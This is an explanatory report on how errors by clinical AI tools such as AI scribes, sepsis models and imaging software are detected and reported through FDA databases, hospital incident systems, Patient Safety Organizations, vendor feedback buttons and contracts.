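Devices with adverse event reports are much more likely to have been recalled. In Lin and colleagues' data, companies recalled 14 of the 36 devices with reports (39%) and 26 of the 655 without (4%). In Ren and colleagues' data, they recalled 14 of 52 (27%) and 29 of 851 (3%). But in both studies, about two thirds of the recalled devices had no linked report. Ren's team also searched safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices in its study had neither a linked FDA report nor a European notice.

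Some of those recalls were for minor matters, such as poor documentation of quality procedures, and the researchers may have failed to match some reports. The two studies also cover many of the same devices, so they don't independently confirm each other. But other recalls were for problems that could harm a patient, including incorrect doses, lost scans and images flipped left to right, so a lack of reports in MAUDE is weak evidence that a device works properly.

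It is less clear what usually goes wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. Companies had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with recorded problems of this kind. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that these devices had 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7, which includes no difference in risk. They also recorded only whether a device had ever had a use-related problem, which may not have been the reason for its recall.

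*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes recorded for the recalls themselves. Software design accounted for 68 of 162 AI device recalls (42%), compared with 7% of recalls of all devices that had reached the market by the same route. Use error accounted for only two. The recorded causes come mainly from manufacturers, and another 37 recalls were still under investigation, so these figures have their own bias, but they are more direct evidence of why companies recalled the products.

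The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation, when few clinicians would have had much experience with the device.

### Devices with no reports at all

Very few adverse event reports have been about stand-alone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under software product codes from 2015 to 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices.

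In *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, the consultancy Hardian Health lists ten product codes for stand-alone AI software, covering 244 devices, that it says have never had an adverse event report or a recall in the United States. The devices include software that moves urgent scans up the queue, looks for possible cancers and fractures, and detects polyps during colonoscopy.

The count of 244 devices is plausible. Hardian Health counts 83 devices in the largest group, software that flags urgent scans, and Alshahrani found 86 entries for that group on the FDA's list. But each entry is an authorisation, and companies often obtain several for successive versions of one product. Aidoc, for example, has 35 entries for six product names. The 244 devices therefore probably represent fewer than 244 products.

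The consultancy's claim that none of these devices has ever had a report is wrong. Babic and colleagues' table lists two reports about software that flags urgent scans, one labelled a malfunction and the other an injury. Without that group, the claim covers 161 devices. The consultancy's search seems to have missed other reports too. It found one for software that predicts problems from a patient's vital signs, where Babic and colleagues had already found seven. Still, two reports for more than 80 authorisations is very few. The academic studies also found no linked reports for most devices (655 of 691 in one and 851 of 903 in the other).

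Hardian Health considers three explanations: nobody uses the devices, they make no errors, or nobody reports the errors. It favours the third.

Low use probably explains part of the lack of reports. Hospitals may not have bought an authorised product, and many products are new. Lin and colleagues found reports for 2.0% of devices authorised since 2021, compared with 7.1% of older ones. But low use is a poor explanation for the lack of reports about software that flags urgent scans. The FDA authorised the first such product in 2018 and has since granted 85 more authorisations, which companies would be unlikely to have kept seeking if hospitals weren't interested.

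The devices almost certainly make some errors. Even a head CT tool that misses only four haemorrhages a year in one hospital would miss about 400 a year across 100 similar hospitals.

However, the FDA's reporting rule might require the manufacturer to report only a few of those 400 missed cancers, so the lack of reports is partly consistent with the rule. Hardian Health goes too far in suggesting that every missed cancer should lead to a mandatory report.

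Manufacturers differ widely in how much they report, and the rule does not explain why. The Swedish maker of RayStation, which plans radiotherapy, reported small problems to the FDA more than 90 times. HeartFlow regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. Hardian Health notes that a couple of manufacturers like these submitted most of the reports in their product codes. Their competitors' software is unlikely to be almost free of comparable errors. Together with the recalls that had no accompanying report, this suggests that many companies either do not hear about errors or do not report them. It is unknown how much of the lack of reports is due to this rather than to low use or the narrow rule.

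Clinicians also contribute to underreporting. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency department tool that physicians find unhelpful and ignore. The physicians would not consider this a malfunction, so the manufacturer would never hear of it. Similarly, if a radiologist spots a haemorrhage that the software missed and moves on to the next scan without reporting it, MAUDE has no record of the error. In the older analysis of 266 reports, manufacturers had filed 241, hospitals and other facilities 11, and volunteers 14.

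## How do hospitals and patient safety bodies collect reports about AI?

Nurses and physicians rarely write to the FDA about AI, but they routinely report safety problems to their own hospitals. In *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, Kepner and Jones (2026) counted 326,672 reports from hospitals and other facilities in Pennsylvania alone. Hospital incident systems could record mistakes by AI scribes and chatbots that the FDA's rules don't cover, but so far they have recorded very few.

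### How AI drops out of a report

Suppose again that nobody catches the insulin error and a hospital doctor orders 40 units instead of 14. The patient's blood sugar drops dangerously overnight. A nurse treats her and files a patient safety event report.

On a typical form, the nurse chooses an event type, rates the harm and describes what happened in a few sentences. "Medication error" is the obvious type. The nurse knows the dose was too high but has never seen the clinic's AI scribe, so has no reason to mention it.

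A patient safety manager reads the report, checks the category and severity, and decides who should investigate. Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, expects them to notify their leaders of an event that harmed a patient, investigate it and correct the problem (*Comprehensive Accreditation Manual for Hospitals*, 2025). The investigator, perhaps a pharmacist, traces the dose to the clinic note. If nothing in the note shows that AI drafted it, the investigator traces the error no further than the physician who signed it. The hospital concludes that the physician made a documentation error and reminds staff to confirm insulin doses with patients. The scribe goes on confusing "fourteen" with "forty", and the reminder may be the only feedback the nurse gets.

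The usual event categories make this outcome likely because they describe what happened to the patient, not which software was involved. Press Ganey (2026), a company that runs a Patient Safety Organization, analysed 870,733 safety events from 194 health systems. Nearly 78% were in five categories: care management, medication, procedures, delays in diagnosis and treatment, and falls. AI could contribute to an event in any of them.

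Events that fit no standard type end up under "other", where they are hard to find again. AHRQ's *NPSD Data Spotlights* describes an analysis of 57,234 such hospital reports, a random sample of those that Patient Safety Organizations submitted in a year. AHRQ used software to look for common themes in the text.

### The Veterans Affairs search

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the military health system share an incident reporting system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. For its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), the VA's Office of Inspector General searched the system for any mention of AI and found none.

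The review does not give the search terms or the period covered, but VA staff were using AI. The department gives them two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information. An online discussion site for VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff had shared 135 prompts through an internal app, and the inspectors classed 79 of these as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes.

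Not all of those users were treating patients, and the VA cannot measure how much the tools are used for clinical work. Still, something worth reporting very likely happened. VA OIG cites a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found a 1.5% rate of hallucinations (false information presented as fact). The researchers judged that 44% of these hallucinations could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

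The incident form's drop-down list of causes did not include AI. The VA's National Center for Patient Safety had asked the Defense Health Agency in 2025 to add it, but had not received a formal decision. The centre's AI lead told the inspectors that a safety manager may classify an event by the patient's outcome and never identify the AI tool's role. The VA could not search for such cases afterward because its records did not show which text AI had written.

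The VA classed its ambient scribe as "high-impact" AI, which requires testing before use and continued monitoring. It did not class its chat tools this way, although most of the clinical prompts that staff had shared were for tasks similar to the scribe's. VA leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record.

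VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned in January that the VA had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. The safety centre now plans to add an AI category to the form, look for AI's role when it investigates the causes of events, and teach staff to recognise and report AI-related events. The VA expects to finish this work by April 2027. The new category will help only when someone suspects AI was involved, so the nurse in the insulin case would still choose "medication error".

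### Pennsylvania's mostly favourable reports

Pennsylvania has one of the world's largest collections of patient safety reports, with more than 5.3 million from acute and ambulatory care. Unusually for a US state, it requires facilities to report events that caused no serious harm, which made up 96% of the reports in 2025. This makes the collection a good place to check whether AI errors appear in ordinary incident reports.

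Matthew Taylor, a researcher at the state's Patient Safety Authority, searched a sample of the reports for events that AI had caused, prevented or detected (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor, 2025). The Authority (2025) published the results in its October newsletter. AI appeared mainly in reports about reading images, interpreting data from patient monitors, dictating notes and watching for patients about to get out of bed. The events happened in both small and large hospitals.

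According to most of the reports, AI prevented or caught a problem. In many cases it found something on an image that a person had missed. The bed-monitoring reports were more mixed, because the software often correctly predicted that a patient was about to get up but staff arrived too late to prevent a fall.

Very few reports named AI as a cause. In some of those, the AI had misread an image. In another, a new AI program for a monitoring device overwhelmed staff with notifications, and they were then reportedly slow to notice an urgent finding.

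These results do not show that AI prevents more harm than it causes, because favourable reports are easier to find than unfavourable ones. People file incident reports when something goes wrong. If a radiologist misses a fracture and AI finds it, the radiologist's error is the event, and the person reporting it will naturally mention that AI caught it. If the AI and the radiologist both miss the fracture, the person who eventually reports it may not mention the software.

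The search had other limits, most of which the authority acknowledges. The authority called the study preliminary and did not publish the sample size or the number of AI reports. Reviewers can miss AI's involvement if the reporter does not write "AI", "artificial intelligence" or the product's name. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, and a clinician who follows a poor recommendation may not discover the mistake until much later. If AI contributed to only one in a thousand of the events reported in 2025, that would be more than 300 events.

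Some clinicians may also be unsure what counts as an event. In the Betsy Lehman Center interview *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs the authority's research, raised the question of whether rejecting an AI recommendation because it does not suit the patient is a reportable event or an ordinary part of using the tool. A sensible answer would depend on what might have happened if the clinician had followed the recommendation. A recommendation for a dangerous dose is a near miss even if the clinician rejects it immediately, but a merely unhelpful suggestion is not.

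The authority has asked staff to write "AI" in the description of the event, along with the name of the software or device. This requires no change to the form. Jones also hopes that large language models will let researchers search for ideas instead of exact words. Such a search could find a report that "the computer outlined the wrong bone", but not the nurse's report about the insulin overdose, because nothing in it refers to the scribe.

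### Duke Health's AI flag

Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). Joyce and colleagues describe Duke Health's reporting design, which covers most of the points at which a report could omit AI's involvement.

Before Duke staff start using an AI tool, they learn its known risks and where to report problems. They report safety events through Duke's existing Safety Reporting System and can flag that AI was involved. An advantage of a flag over a separate "AI" event type is that a medication error can still be counted as a medication error, while the report also reaches people who understand the software.

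The flag adds two people to the normal safety review: a clinical reviewer with AI expertise and a monitor from the central AI governance team. They work with the tool's clinical owner and model owner, the named employees accountable for it. In the insulin case, someone responsible for the scribe would have to examine the error, instead of leaving the pharmacist to trace the dose back to a signature.

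The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, its root cause and what Duke did about it. The reviewer also records the potential for harm, even if staff intervened in time or no harm occurred. The owners then carry out the fix, and the most serious events go to AI governance leaders.

The owners who help investigate a tool know the most about how it works, but because they chose or built it, they may be inclined to blame the user. The clinical reviewer and the central monitor are a check on this. Nicoleta Economou, who directs Duke's AI governance programme, told an audience in March 2026 that the reviewers would work with the owners on the root cause but "make their own determination".

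A separate repository collects staff concerns that are not safety events, such as complaints that a tool is awkward to use, seems unfair to some patients or does not fit the way staff work. These complaints can give early warning of harm. For example, nurses might complain for months that a sepsis alert goes off for nearly every patient recovering from surgery. If one of them later dismisses an alert for a patient who really has sepsis, a reviewer who might otherwise have blamed carelessness can look up the earlier complaints and see that the nurse had good reason to distrust the tool.

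Duke also has dashboards that show how many issues, safety events and high-severity events involve each AI tool, and where. The counts are normalised, or adjusted for some measure of scale, such as how often staff use the tool. If staff raised 12 issues about a scribe used in 60,000 visits and six about a sepsis model used for 3,000 patients, the scribe would have twice as many issues, but the sepsis model would have ten times the rate, at 20 per 10,000 uses instead of two. Few other sources of AI incident reports allow this comparison.

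It isn't yet clear how well the design works in practice. The white paper, which Economou wrote with two co-authors, gives no figures for the events staff have flagged or any changes Duke made as a result. In March 2026, she described the flag as something Duke was introducing.

### MedStar's option and Ratwani's tests

MedStar Health, a hospital group in the Washington and Baltimore area, has also added a way to report AI concerns to its incident system. Raj Ratwani, who directs its centre for human factors (the study of how people work with tools and systems), called this "a weak solution" at the same event. He expects it to miss most problems because staff may notice something is wrong without connecting it to the AI.

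Some errors will go unreported because clinicians don't notice them. Healthcare Innovation reports Ratwani's account of simulation studies in which physicians used AI-written drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it.

This criticism also applies to Duke's flag, because its AI reviewers join only after somebody has linked the event to AI. Safety staff could partly solve the problem by adding the flag themselves. Joyce and colleagues recommend that every health system keep a searchable inventory of its clinical AI tools. A reviewer who received a report of late sepsis treatment could then check whether a sepsis model was running on that ward, even if the nurse who filed the report had never heard of the model. Some health systems already require an AI specialist or governance employee to review every report that might involve a clinical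 AI tool.

Ratwani would rather test the tools regularly. He would base the tests on an evaluation from the Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that rates hospitals. In that evaluation, hospitals enter orders for fictional patients and check whether their software warns them about the dangerous ones. To test an AI scribe similarly, a hospital could play it the same recorded visits every three months and after each update, including some with easily confused doses such as "fourteen" and "forty" units.

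This kind of test does not depend on a busy physician noticing an error. It also lets the hospital calculate an error rate, because it knows how many recordings it played. But the test can find only the kinds of error its designers thought to include, so they still need staff reports to learn about others. Ratwani accepts that hospitals need an immediate way to report problems, and MedStar was still working towards the recurring tests when he spoke.

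Another story in the Patient Safety Authority newsletter, which does not involve AI, shows how much easier reporting is when staff can run a test themselves. At about 10 pm on a Sunday, a nurse noticed that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an abnormal heart rhythm. She sent herself a test page, which did not arrive, and found that every other nurse's pager on the unit had failed too. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. She posted a nurse at the heart monitors, and engineers restored the alarms by 12:30 am.

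A nurse who suspects that a sepsis model has stopped working has no simple way to test it. The absence of alerts could mean that the model has failed or that none of the patients has sepsis.

### Patient Safety Organizations and legal privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects "patient safety work product". This includes reports and analyses that a provider prepares for a Patient Safety Organization and sends to it, if they could help to improve care, as well as the organization's own analyses. Under *§ 299b–22* of the U.S. Code, this material is privileged, so in most cases nobody can subpoena it, use it as evidence in a lawsuit or demand it under freedom of information law. It is also confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material can face a civil penalty. Exceptions include evidence of a crime, which a judge must first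 examine in private.

The privilege covers the investigation but not the underlying facts. If the hospital in the insulin case works with a Patient Safety Organization, the protection would probably apply as follows:

| Material | Privileged? |
|---|---|
| The signed clinic note with the wrong dose | No, because it is part of the medical record |
| A copy of that note sent to the Patient Safety Organization | No, because sending it does not change its status |
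| The nurse's report, if written for the organisation and sent to it | Yes |
| The hospital's analysis of the causes, if prepared for the organisation and sent to it | Yes |
| The scribe vendor's recording and software logs | Probably not, because they exist separately |

The patient could still sue based on the clinic note, but she could not use the hospital's analysis of why nobody had noticed the error.

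The Act's privilege does not cover information that a provider collects separately from its "patient safety evaluation system", the process it uses to gather material for the Patient Safety Organization. A separate inbox for AI complaints might therefore fall outside the privilege unless the hospital makes it part of that process.

The privilege can also make it harder to tell the vendor about an error. The Act allows providers to send protected material about a regulated product to the FDA, but it has no similar exception for sending it to manufacturers. A hospital could send the vendor a version that does not identify the patient or the clinicians, although that version would lose its protection, or it could write a separate report based on the ordinary records. Neither is very difficult, but a cautious hospital lawyer may prefer to send nothing.

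A hospital cannot use the privilege to avoid its duty to report device-related deaths and serious injuries, because the Act leaves the FDA's reporting requirements unchanged.

*The Patient Safety Organization Program*, a September 2025 review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), concluded that the programme had helped some hospitals but fallen short as a way for the whole country to learn from errors. Twenty years after the Act became law, some hospitals were still unsure how far the protection extended and were reluctant to share data. Definitions of harm also varied so much that it was difficult to combine reports or analyse national trends.

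Both problems are likely to affect AI reports. Suppose ten hospitals each see one serious error from the same AI scribe. If three don't share their reports and the other seven classify the error in different ways, the national database may not show a pattern. AHRQ, which oversees the programme, agreed with all four of the inspector general's recommendations. By March 2026 it had carried out two, including one to clarify the limits on using the national database's data. The recommendation to align the programme better with other federal safety work remained open.

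### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

In September 2025, Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group that develops standards for medical AI, published guidance for hospitals called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. One of its seven elements is "Voluntary, Blinded Reporting of AI Safety-Related Events". "Blinded" means that the shared report does not identify the patient or the organisation.

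The two bodies recommend that hospitals treat AI-related harm and near misses like other patient safety events. Their examples are unsafe recommendations, a serious drop in performance after an update, and biased outputs. They advise hospitals to record such events in their internal systems and, where appropriate, send details without identifying information to a Patient Safety Organization or similar body. If the tool is a regulated device, they advise hospitals to report through the FDA's channels too.

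The guidance has a much wider scope than the FDA's rules. It covers clinical documentation, scheduling and billing software as well as diagnostic tools, so the insulin error would count. Joint Commission and CHAI argue that voluntary reporting lets hospitals learn from one another without a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. But they do not specify a form, a deadline or a single organisation to receive the reports, so hospitals that follow the guidance could still send their reports to different places.

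Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this work in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* lists its five areas: governance; data management; reducing risk and bias; monitoring and evaluating performance; and transparency, education and training. The programme certifies organisations, not AI products. Event reporting was a separate element of the guidance but is not one of the five areas. The detailed standards on monitoring may include it.

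CHAI had released playbooks a few days earlier to help hospitals put the guidance into practice. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists eight elements, and event reporting is not a separate element here either. The closest is "Education, Training, and Feedback".

The certification could still encourage hospitals to set up a reporting process, but Joint Commission would have trouble checking how well they use it. U.S. law bars an accrediting body from requiring a hospital to reveal its communications with a Patient Safety Organization. Inspectors could ask to see the policy and the form, but not the AI reports the hospital sent to the organization.

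The guidance also cited CHAI's planned Health AI Registry as an example of how voluntary reporting could improve care. The registry that followed seems to have a different purpose. CHAI's *Building Trust Together* describes it as a public registry for model cards, which summarise what an AI tool is for and how well it performs, with a common intake process for vendors and health systems. Founding partners began testing the registry in late 2025. Model cards could help a hospital choose an AI scribe, but they don't replace reports of the scribe's errors after the hospital buys it.

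### ECRI's Problem Reporting Network

ECRI's network comes closer to the independent body that Joint Commission and CHAI had in mind. ECRI had already named AI in diagnosis the top patient safety concern for 2026 (*AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access*). When it expanded the network in August, it asked clinicians and health systems across the United States to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error or created a risk.

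The words "may have" make reporting easier, because nobody has to prove a malfunction first. ECRI says its clinical and engineering experts triage and investigate every submission. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI sends manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators a hazard report that recommends ways to reduce the risk.

An ordinary incident system cannot warn other hospitals in this way, and a Patient Safety Organization can do so only within its confidentiality rules. ECRI can also investigate products that the FDA does not regulate. It cannot make a vendor hand over logs or fix a fault, so its influence depends on vendors cooperating and hospitals taking its warnings seriously.

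Hospitals should check what legal protection they have before they send a detailed account. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network is confidential, but the federal privilege depends on reporting to a Patient Safety Organization. ECRI runs one with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which has collected more than eight million safety reports. It presents the network as a complement to that organization, so a hospital should not assume that the same privilege covers both. The physician in the insulin case could avoid much of this difficulty by sending only the number spoken, the number written and the name of the scribe.

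## What do vendors' feedback buttons capture?

The physician in the insulin case could probably report the error most easily in the scribe itself. Many AI tools have a feedback button beside the output. Using it takes a second or two because the software already has the details of the user, visit and draft. The physician would have to type those details into an incident form.

The simplest feedback buttons are a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. From a thumbs-down, the vendor learns that somebody disliked the output but not why, so on the insulin note it could mean a dangerous dose or too many bullet points. A text box is more useful if the physician types something like "said 14 units, wrote 40". Other tools use a rating scale. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) describes two organisations that put rating links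 in every alert their staff saw in the health record and collected the responses for 30 months.

Some feedback forms are in a menu, further from the output. In iKnowMed, a records system for cancer clinics, users click a question mark at the top of the screen, choose "Decision Support Feedback" and answer several questions, according to Ontada's user guide, *Submit feedback on Clinical Decision Support (CDS)*. Ontada is the system's vendor.

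Buttons also need an output to sit beside, so a nurse cannot use one to report a sepsis alert that never appeared.

### Who receives the feedback

Hospital staff may read the feedback themselves, as they do at the two organisations that put feedback links in their alerts. In iKnowMed, users with the right permission can see every comment in a report. Feedback on an AI scribe may go straight to the vendor.

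If the tool is a medical device, a typed comment can trigger the same FDA reporting duties as a phone call to the manufacturer. A radiologist who types "missed a bleed on the left" into the feedback box of a head CT tool has made a complaint, even if the vendor labelled the box "Help us improve".

A thumbs-down with no comment is harder to classify because the radiologist hasn't alleged a specific problem. A careful manufacturer would ask what went wrong, but might not get an answer.

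Most scribes are probably not medical devices, although *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls their legal status ambiguous. A scribe vendor can therefore usually treat a report such as "wrote 40 units" like any other customer comment.

### Comments on a scribe in San Francisco

Dai and colleagues studied what physicians wrote in the feedback box of Abridge's AI scribe. The physicians worked in outpatient clinics at the University of California, San Francisco, and had chosen to use the scribe. Between June 2024 and early October 2025, 470 of them used it for 50,123 visits. They left written comments on 467 of those visits, or 0.93%. All the comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians, and one physician wrote 151 of them.

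The researchers first used software to group comments with similar meanings. This produced 11 groups and left 148 comments ungrouped, many of which clearly described safety problems. The researchers then read the groups and discarded four that seemed irrelevant to safety. These consisted mostly of praise, fragments such as "Hi" and the single word "comprehensive".

That left 390 comments, which the researchers called safety-related. They ran the software again on these and got clearer groups:

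| Group | Comments | Share | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors | 72 | 18.5% | Misspelled drug names, wrong doses, vague instructions for changing a dose |
| Sleep medicine | 67 | 17.2% | Missing symptoms, missing phone number for the sleep centre |
| Wording and references to patients | 61 | 15.6% | Misspelled names, wrong pronouns, overly formal language |
| Records of discussions | 59 | 15.1% | Missing surgical options and risks, missing examination findings |
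| Misattribution | 37 | 9.5% | Confusion between patient and caregiver, wrong past diagnoses |
| Formatting and organisation | 34 | 8.7% | Text in the wrong section, disorganised notes |
| Assessment and plan | 32 | 8.2% | Missing information, repetition |
| History, assessment and plan | 28 | 7.2% | Missing diagnoses, problems that nobody had discussed |

Medication errors were the largest group, at about one comment for every 700 visits. This group would include both the insulin error and a harmless misspelling of a drug's name, and the study does not separate the two.

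The label "safety-related" is too broad for some of these comments. The two groups about wording and formatting make up almost a quarter of the 390 comments, and a missing phone number is usually an inconvenience. Some of these complaints could still matter, though. For instance, a wrong pronoun might mean the scribe has confused the patient with her husband, whose medical history may now be in her note.

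The filter also seems to have removed reports of a real hazard. One discarded group was mostly praise but included complaints about transcription when an interpreter was present. When the researchers had the language model GPT-4o summarise the comments, it listed interpreter problems as a theme in the full set but not in the filtered set. A hospital would want to know about these problems because a patient who needs an interpreter may be less able to spot a wrong dose in written instructions.

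Volunteered feedback also depends on who chooses to comment. The sleep medicine group appears to come largely from one sleep specialist who commented often, so it does not show that the scribe was worse at sleep medicine than at cardiology, for example. The group still appeared when the researchers kept no more than ten comments from each physician. If the specialist had never used the feedback box, sleep medicine might not have appeared in the results.

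Dai and colleagues also analysed 428 survey responses from 279 physicians, most of whom used other vendors' scribes. Some reported wrongly recorded immunisations, and others described invented diagnoses and examination findings. But some physicians thought the scribe made fewer mistakes than they did when typing while listening. The survey gives a broader picture than the comments, but a comment is easier to investigate because it belongs to a particular visit.

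The researchers treat their results as signals that safety problems exist, not as a measure of how common those problems are. They note that a physician may correct an error without reporting it.

### Ratings on request at UC Davis

A hospital can also ask for feedback instead of waiting for it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Sandra Taylor, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at UC Davis Health in Sacramento, in which 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. The hospital asked each physician to rate ten drafts on each of two days. They rated 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

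In the survey, physicians reported whether the scribe had included real information that did not belong in each draft, left out something they would have written, or made anything up, and whether the note showed bias that might lead to unfair treatment. They rated the potential harm of each error if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

Omissions were the most common problem, affecting 64 drafts (18%). Hallucinations appeared in 41 drafts (11.5%), information that should have been left out in 33 (9.3%), and bias in four (1.1%). In 242 drafts (68%), the physician had no concerns.

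The paper describes 337 of the 356 drafts (94.7%) as free from significant errors, meaning those with a harm rating of 4 or 5. This definition excludes some worrying mistakes rated 3, such as a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an instruction, contrary to the physician's plan, to increase a dose if symptoms improved. The remaining 19 drafts (5.3%) contained at least one error rated 4 or 5, such as an improper medication dose in the plan.

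These ratings are subjective. Each physician judged notes from their own visits, and two physicians might score the same omission differently. The physicians may also have missed errors, as physicians often did in the simulation studies of AI-drafted messages that Raj Ratwani described.

### Why the two sites differ so much

Physicians at Davis had a concern about 32% of the drafts they rated, and physicians in San Francisco commented on 0.93% of visits. These rates are not directly comparable. The two hospitals ran their scribes over different periods, and the products may have differed. The Davis physicians were early adopters who had agreed to look for faults, and their survey counted small omissions that few people would bother to report. The San Francisco figure includes praise.

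Even so, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap. The San Francisco physicians used the scribe for an average of about 107 visits each, yet 88% of them never wrote a comment. At the Davis rates, a physician with that many visits would have seen about 34 drafts with some error, including five or six with a potentially serious one.

The total of 467 comments is just as hard to explain. At the Davis rate, about 2,700 of the San Francisco drafts would have contained a potentially serious error. Even if every comment had described one of these errors, the comments would have covered only about one in six. The San Francisco scribe could have been much better than the one at Davis, but the comments could have covered every serious error only if fewer than 1% of its drafts contained one. More likely, most physicians fixed or missed the errors and left no comment.

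Requested ratings are also incomplete. Entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, and the project team sent regular reminders, but most physicians rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested of each of them. The hospital received 356 ratings, 57% of the 620 it had requested.

Physicians might keep responding for longer if they were asked to do less. If a hospital with 470 physicians asked each of them to rate one randomly chosen draft a week, and 57% did so, it would have more than 500 ratings after two weeks. That is more than the San Francisco comment box collected in 16 months. The ratings would also come from far more people and would let the hospital estimate the drafts' error rate.

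The comment box would still be worth keeping, because a survey mostly collects answers to the questions its designers thought of. The Davis survey, for example, had no question about whether an interpreter was present.

The Davis team also measured how much physicians edited the drafts, which requires no extra effort from them. Physicians changed 9% of the words in the median draft and left 14.9% of the drafts untouched. An untouched draft might be perfect or unread, so the second figure is hard to interpret alone. Taylor suggests watching for trends in heavily edited and unedited notes, which could show that physicians are checking less carefully.

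### The federal rule on feedback

A federal rule requires some health records software to collect feedback, but it does not cover most AI. The rule is part of a certification programme run by ONC, the health department's office for health information technology. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians had a certified system, according to survey data that ASTP/ONC (2025) cited when it proposed changes to the programme.

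Under the rule set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), certified software must let users give electronic feedback on "evidence-based" decision support. It must also let designated staff export that feedback, along with the action the user took, the user's name, the date and the location. The rule does not require the export to include the software version or any harm to the patient.

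Evidence-based tools apply rules that people have written from research or guidelines, such as a reminder to check a patient's kidney function before prescribing a certain drug. The regulation puts tools that learn patterns from training data, including most sepsis models, in a separate "predictive" category, which the feedback requirement does not mention. A certified system must therefore let a nurse comment on the kidney reminder, but vendors can choose whether to allow comments on the sepsis score.

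For predictive tools, the rule instead requires vendors to manage risks and give hospitals 31 facts about each tool, including its known risks, its performance and how often the vendor updates it. But according to the clarifications on ONC's *Decision support interventions* page, a records vendor does not have to supply these facts for another company's tool, even one whose output appears in its records system, unless it offers the tool as part of its own product.

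ONC has now decided to drop both requirements for predictive tools. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a letter from GAO, the congressional watchdog. The old requirements were therefore still in force in early December. ASTP/ONC's proposal kept the feedback requirement for evidence-based tools and only renumbered it. If the final rule did the same, vendors will still have to collect comments on the kidney reminder but will no longer have to tell hospitals how well the sepsis model performs.

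In the proposal, ASTP/ONC argued that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the 31 facts. It had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, accepts that few clinicians read them at the bedside but argues that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy, govern and check AI tools.

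The commentary has the better argument. A safety team that looks up a sepsis model's stated accuracy during an investigation has no reason to publish that it did so, so the lack of public evidence tells us little about whether teams did this. However, Nonalgorithmic goes too far in saying that developers will have no federal requirement to keep monitoring a predictive tool's performance after release. If the tool is a medical device, its maker must still investigate complaints and report some failures to the FDA.

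### What the contract decides

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase agreements and ask for them again with every model update. A hospital that wants to learn from feedback also needs access to the comments and the records behind them. In the insulin case, the physician replaced "40" with "14" before signing, so the original draft may exist only on the vendor's servers. The recording of the visit may be there too. If the physician had missed the error and the vendor deleted recordings after 30 days, an investigator looking into an overdose six weeks later could not have checked what the patient said. Keeping recordings longer would help, but it would expose more patients' private conversations if someone broke into the system.

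The Davis pilot shows that access to a vendor's data can fail even when the vendor cooperates. Because of technical problems, the vendor could supply note-by-note editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, and none for dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynaecology.

The contract should also require the vendor to announce software changes. Suppose comments about wrong doses rise from two a month to eight. If the hospital knows that the vendor installed a new speech model on the 3rd, it can compare drafts from before and after that date rather than risk spending weeks testing microphones.

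Confidentiality terms can stop a hospital from sharing what it finds. A clause that protects "performance information", for example, might make a safety manager hesitate to send another hospital a screenshot of a wrong dose. Federal certification rules bar developers of certified health records software from restricting what customers tell government agencies, accreditors and Patient Safety Organizations about hazards and adverse events. A company that sells only an uncertified AI scribe isn't covered by those rules, so the hospital should write the same freedom to report into the contract.

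Under a hold-harmless clause, the hospital or practice agrees not to hold the vendor responsible for harm from the tool, and may also have to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues. Vendors can justify this by pointing to their terms of use, which may require a clinician to check every draft. If the woman with diabetes received 40 units and sued the scribe's vendor, her physician's practice could have to pay the vendor's lawyers.

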